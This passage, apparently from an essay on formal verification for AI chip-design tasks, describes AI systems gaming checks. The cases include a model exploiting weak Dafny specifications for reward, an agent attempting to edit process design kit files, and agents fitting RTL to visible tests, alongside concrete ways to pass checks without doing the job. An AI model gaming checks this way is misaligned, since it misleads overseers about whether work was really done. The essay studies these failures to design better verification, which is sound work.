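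A formal app's guarantee is narrower than the framework's. It covers the circuit the AI produces but not what the AI does while designing the circuit, such as interfering with the computer the AI runs on.

Few people can write formal specifications. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) calls specification and producing proofs the two main bottlenecks in formal verification. In one project to check a research-level theorem by computer, expert mathematicians needed a month just to state the key intermediate result formally.

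Kumar and Garrabrant raise the same difficulty. If the AI can't model people, then either people or other systems that don't model people must turn useful tasks into precise ones. A formal app, which fills in templates from a table, is such a system for a narrow range of tasks.

### Four task packets

A task packet contains everything the AI receives, along with the checks its answer must pass. The table compares three packets the apps can support with one they can't.

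| Task | What the AI receives | What the checker tests | What a person supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a register block | Register map, port list, bus rules | Reset values, reads, writes, access rules and locks | The map, and rules for simultaneous writes by hardware and software |
| Wire a subsystem | Port lists of finished blocks, connection table | Every connection, and whether each signal can change | The table |
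| Shrink a circuit | Existing RTL, assumptions, limits on delay and power | Equivalence to the existing RTL, then area, delay and power | A trusted design, the assumptions and the limits |
| Write a good arbiter | Port list | General rules only | Nothing that defines "good" |

**Building a register block.** The app generates most of the checks from the map, but a block that answered every read with an error, or never accepted a request, would pass OpenTitan's register assertions. Two more properties exclude these answers. They are for a bus that handles one request at a time and whose sender holds each request until the block accepts it:

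```systemverilog
// The block accepts every request within four cycles
request |-> ##[0:4] accept

// Every legal request gets a response without an error
accept && legal |-> ##[1:4] (response && !error)
```

A script can work out from the map whether a request is legal. A person has to choose the limit of four cycles, but can do so once for all the registers.

This task hardly needs an AI, since OpenTitan's generator already writes the register RTL from the map with one command. An AI would be useful only for work the generator can't do, such as supporting an unusual bus or making the block smaller. The packet would still make a good first test, because an engineer could compare the AI's block with the generator's.

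To wire a subsystem, the AI writes only the module that connects the finished blocks, which the checker treats as black boxes. If the AI ties an input to 0 when the table lists another block's output as its source, the property for that connection fails.

Conditional connections are easier to cheat on. In the shared-pad example, the UART must reach the pad when `sel` is 1. If the AI also designs the logic that produces `sel`, it can hold `sel` at 0, and the property passes because its condition is never met. The packet therefore needs a cover property to check that `sel` can become 1, as well as the usual checks that the pad can rise and fall while `sel` stays at 1.

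The table should also define every input of every block under every condition, including the inputs that should be constant. An unlisted wire then can't affect any block without breaking a property. If the table leaves out some inputs, the AI could connect them to anything.

When the task is to shrink a circuit, the existing design specifies every output in every cycle, except any that a person has marked as irrelevant. Replacing an output with a constant therefore fails the check unless the original output was constant too. *ARES* (2026) describes an AI system in which a language model edits the best version so far. The system checks each candidate against the original design before synthesizing it, and keeps the candidate only if it improves a combined score for power, performance and area.

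A combined score can be high even when some of the quantities it measures get worse. Bhadra's benchmark for AI chip designers, GateTruth, averages the improvements in area, delay and power by multiplying them and taking the cube root. A circuit with one-tenth of the area but twice the delay and twice the power gets ∛(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.36, which Bhadra converts to 90.5 points out of 100. A person should therefore set a separate limit for each quantity that matters.

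*ChipArc* (2026) reports a larger optimisation, of a circuit that performs a calculation used in RSA encryption, although its formal check was bounded. Language models proposed changes, but acceptance depended only on measurements and checks by other tools. The final version had 68% less area, took 74% fewer clock cycles and used 83% less energy per operation, for $55 in model costs. The gains over an expert's design would probably be smaller, because the original was a simple AI-generated design.

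*ChipArc*'s formal stage also checked the rules for starting and finishing an operation. It found that the generated circuit ignored a one-cycle start signal that arrived just as the previous operation finished. The ordinary tests missed this because they always left a gap between operations. A 12-step counterexample led to an eight-line repair. If the faulty circuit had been the only reference, an equivalence check would have accepted any replacement with the same fault.

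**Writing a good arbiter.** The generated checks accept the unfair arbiter, in which port 0 can keep the other three ports waiting forever. If the AI's goal is to minimise area, it can do even worse:

```systemverilog
assign gnt      = 4'b0000;
assign data_out = 0;
```

This arbiter never grants a request. It still needs the control register from the map, but it has no array index that can go out of range, no unknown value at its outputs and no unreachable branch.

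Cover properties that require each port to be able to win would exclude it. The unfair arbiter would then pass again. It is also likely to be smaller than one that takes turns, which needs a register to remember the last winner, so minimising area would favour the unfair version. To get a fair arbiter, someone has to tell the AI that the ports must take turns.

### The work left for people

Setting these tasks by hand would involve three jobs. The first is writing the properties, and the apps generate nearly all of them in the first three packets. The few that remain, such as the rule that legal reads must succeed, are general enough for an expert to write once and reuse with every map.

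People still have to state their intent, usually in a table. This takes knowledge of the chip but little training in formal verification, as the results at ST-Ericsson suggest. The tables may need more careful review than they do now. An experienced designer who sees a debug register without a lock may suspect an omission and ask about it, but an AI without that background would build the register as described. The table could require an explicit "no lock" entry, so that a script can tell a deliberate choice from an omission.

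The third job is to choose the assumptions, black boxes and waivers, which requires judgement. Even at ST-Ericsson, where scripts generated most of the assertions, engineers wrote every assumption by hand. These choices matter more with an optimising AI, because its objective favours removing any logic that a mistaken assumption makes appear unnecessary.

The AI therefore shouldn't be able to change the assumptions or the checks. Bhadra's benchmark disqualifies an agent that edits any of six protected items, including the test files, formal properties, timing constraints and original design. *CLOSER-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for chip-design agents, rebuilds each submission with clean copies of its scripts. In *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (2026), an agent may add assertions that help a proof finish. The final check takes only the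 agent's assertion file, confirms that it contains no new assumptions and attaches it to a fresh copy of the design.

These precautions don't help if a person chose a bad assumption. It is safest to start with as few assumptions as possible and to prove each one on the block that supplies the input. If the AI finds a counterexample that seems impossible in practice, it can ask for another assumption, but a person who knows the neighbouring block should decide whether to add it.

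A program can check some waivers. *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology for an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026) describes a script that gives the file and line of RTL that justify each coverage waiver. A second check rejects any waiver for code that simulation has already reached. On its first run, it found two faulty waivers, one of which had been in use for weeks. This check can't detect a bad waiver for code that no test has reached.

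### Passing the checks without doing the job

Many generated checks forbid something, so a circuit can often pass by doing less. The table lists some of the simplest ways to cheat, each with a requirement that would exclude it.

| Check | Easy way to pass | Additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No unknown value reaches an output | Hold the output at 0 | The output can rise and fall |
| No array index is out of range | Always use index 0 | Every entry can be selected |
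| No code is unreachable | Delete the code | The circuit keeps a list of protected branches |
| A read returns the right data or an error | Always return an error | Every legal read succeeds |
| Two signals match when a condition holds | Prevent the condition | The condition can occur |

The requirement for unreachable code is different because some unreachable code is useful, such as the default branch that protects a state machine from radiation. Only someone who knows what the branch is for can put it on the list.

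Pairing each prohibition with a cover property is the best general response to this problem, but a single example satisfies a cover property. An arbiter could satisfy all four covers by granting each port once after reset and then stopping. A stronger check requires something to happen every time, as in "every legal read succeeds". The register map contains enough information to write such a rule. For the arbiter, the rule would have to specify which port gets the grant when several request it, which is the missing specification.

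In Tan's experiments, a language model learned to exploit weak checks. Tan trained it to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks each program against a formal specification. The model received a full reward when the verifier accepted its program and a small one if the program only compiled. During training, its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

Tan then examined the model's answers to five of the tasks and found that it was exploiting gaps in the specifications. One task should have required a calculation about packing cowbells, but its specification required only that the result be at least 0, so the model returned 0. In another task, the specification contained a function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. The verifier had worked correctly in both cases. Tan removed tasks whose specifications were weak or gave away the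 answer, which left 1,149 of a wider set of 2,334. In a new run on these, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the original gain came from such shortcuts.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found a similar problem. Models asked to find a general rule could satisfy the checker by listing facts about individual examples instead. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for statements such as "ensures true" because they are easy to verify and a model might learn to prefer them.

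In hardware, the clearest case of cheating comes from *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a set of 50 tasks in analog circuit design. While reviewing the tasks, its developers found attempts to change the temperature coefficients in the process design kit, the files that describe how a factory's transistors behave and that a circuit design must take as given. They responded by moving the final check to a separate environment, which uses clean copies of the tests and transistor models. The agent can submit only its circuit.

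Language models also produce wrong circuits that pass weak tests, without any sign of deliberate cheating. In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (June 2026) reported that an Nvidia agent had completed every task in several chip-design benchmarks, except one with a faulty test. They warned that the agent could see detailed results from the same tests that decided its score, so it might have fitted its RTL to those tests instead of the specification. They did not measure how often this happened.

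*ChipArc* reports results for a different agent on CVDP, one of the same benchmarks. At least 31 of the 448 designs that passed the official tests were wrong. In one, the agent was supposed to repair a network receiver but left the bug in place, so the receiver marked every valid packet as faulty. Six of the test programs could never fail, including one that compared its own model with itself. The true number of errors may be higher, because the researchers compared fewer than half of the designs with a reference, and most of those comparisons covered only 20 cycles after reset.

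An author can look for such weaknesses before giving a packet to an AI. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires every task to pass four trials. A correct solution must succeed, while an empty answer, a copy of the supplied circuit and an answer that only handles the public tests must fail. Similar trials for the register packet could use a block that always returns an error and a block that never responds. For the shrinking packet, an unchanged copy of the original should earn no credit.

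The faults used to test a packet should come from an independent source. In *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build an encryption accelerator and its tests. The tests for the accompanying software libraries caught all 402 faults that the agents had inserted, because the agents improved the tests until they did. On three hardware modules, simulation tests caught only 303 of 399 faults (76%) chosen by a separate tool. The software and hardware figures aren't directly comparable. At least 19 of the missed hardware faults didn't change the circuit's behaviour, but 22 certainly did.

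Park and colleagues also compared AI reviewers with formal checks on flaws that could expose secret keys. The reviewers found the planted flaws in only 3 of 20 sessions, even when they could focus on a single module. The formal checks flagged every flaw, although the team had added one of those checks for the experiment. The result favours proofs over an AI's opinion, provided someone has identified the rule to prove.

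Yu and colleagues recommend letting the agent see helpful diagnostic results while it works but keeping other tests hidden for the final decision. This is similar to Kumar and Garrabrant's exam example, in which a score means more if the student hasn't studied that exam. But hidden checks have to add something new. If neither the visible nor the hidden properties cover fairness, the unfair arbiter passes both.

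Limiting the AI to equivalence tasks avoids most of these problems. A completed proof covers every permitted input sequence, so there are no particular tests to fit. The AI could still exploit a mistaken assumption or a bug in the equivalence checker. A certificate that a separate program can verify, like the one Seufert and Scholl's method produces, reduces the risk from checker bugs. However, an AI limited to equivalence tasks can only improve existing circuits, without fixing their bugs or adding features.

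These precautions are meant for accidental errors and shortcuts, and deliberately hidden circuitry is a harder problem.

### Information about people in design files

Files about registers and wires also contain some information about people. Comments may include engineers' names, email addresses and discussions of customer complaints. A register called `LATE_DEBUG_ENABLE` suggests that someone will debug the chip and that others shouldn't be able to. Register maps usually describe each field in English. *Thoughts on Human Models* notes more generally that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer.

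A script can remove much of this information. After renaming, the timer's entry in the register map could look like this:

```
{ name: "R1",
  regwen: "R2",
  fields: [
    { bits: "7:0", name: "F1",
      swaccess: "rw",   hwaccess: "hro", resval: "16" },
    { bits: "8",   name: "F2",
      swaccess: "ro",   hwaccess: "hwo" },
    { bits: "9",   name: "F3",
      swaccess: "rw1c", hwaccess: "hrw" }
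  ]
}
```

The script would make the same replacements in the RTL and the properties, and people would keep the list of original names to restore them later. Renaming doesn't affect the proofs, because a formal engine uses names only to tell signals apart.

Removing meaningful names may make the AI's work harder. *hdl2v* (2025) describes training a model on pairs of designs in VHDL and Verilog, the two main hardware languages. Removing comments made little difference, but replacing variable names with generic ones significantly reduced the model's performance. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that the effect in software depends on the kind of code. Without meaningful names, models became worse at explaining the purpose of ordinary program classes, but they explained solutions to programming-contest problems about as well as before. An algorithm's structure can show what it does, while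 the purpose of business software may appear only in its names.

By that reasoning, renaming should hinder the AI less when it shrinks a multiplier than when it repairs an unfamiliar controller. The equivalence check also specifies the required behaviour, so the AI doesn't have to infer the designer's purpose.

Newer models seem to cope well with missing names. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-6.1-sol to find eight planted defects in a circuit that connects several blocks. The model succeeded in 3 of 5 valid runs when given a list of gates and wires. It succeeded in 2 of 4 when given only the chip's physical layout, without internal names, though it took about 27% more steps. Further changes to the circuit's structure, including the removal of some named signals, did not reduce the success rate. These samples are small. The model also had a written specification, so the experiment doesn't show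 how well it would work without a description of the circuit's purpose.

The same ability makes renaming less effective at hiding information. In another test, an agent worked out a complete RTL model of an AI accelerator from its layout in less than ten minutes. An AI that can recover a circuit's function may also be able to infer what people use the circuit for.

Some of the information is part of the function and can't be removed. An audio chip that takes 44,100 samples per second reflects the range of human hearing, and a display controller with separate red, green and blue values reflects human colour vision. A stopwatch reveals that people divide a minute into 60 seconds. General arithmetic circuits reveal much less, so they would be safer tasks than controllers for consumer products.

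Supporters of the proposal can reply that none of this gives an AI a useful model of human psychology. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits concerns how much an AI's output depends on knowledge of its reviewers, and an AI can learn almost nothing about them from a reset value of 16. Removing comments, names and descriptions takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if it leaves a little information behind.

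Whether an AI is restricted depends much more on its training than on its task files. The hardware studies described here used general language models, which had learned about people from human writing. Giving such a model a renamed register map doesn't make it a restricted AI. The results show that AI systems can do some of these tasks, but not that a system trained only on technical material could.

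Formal apps might help to train a restricted AI. A script could invent millions of register maps and connection tables that correspond to no real product, and the generated properties could score the AI's answers. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in an artificially generated world would be less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human text and video. The reward would have to be much more robust than the one in Tan's first experiment, since training would repeatedly turn up any answer that passes without doing the job. After Tan removed the weak specifications, a larger model that could revise its answers using the verifier's error messages solved 5.4% of held-out tasks within four attempts before training and 31.1% afterwards. But Tan's models started out as general language models, and it is unknown how far a model could get without that start.
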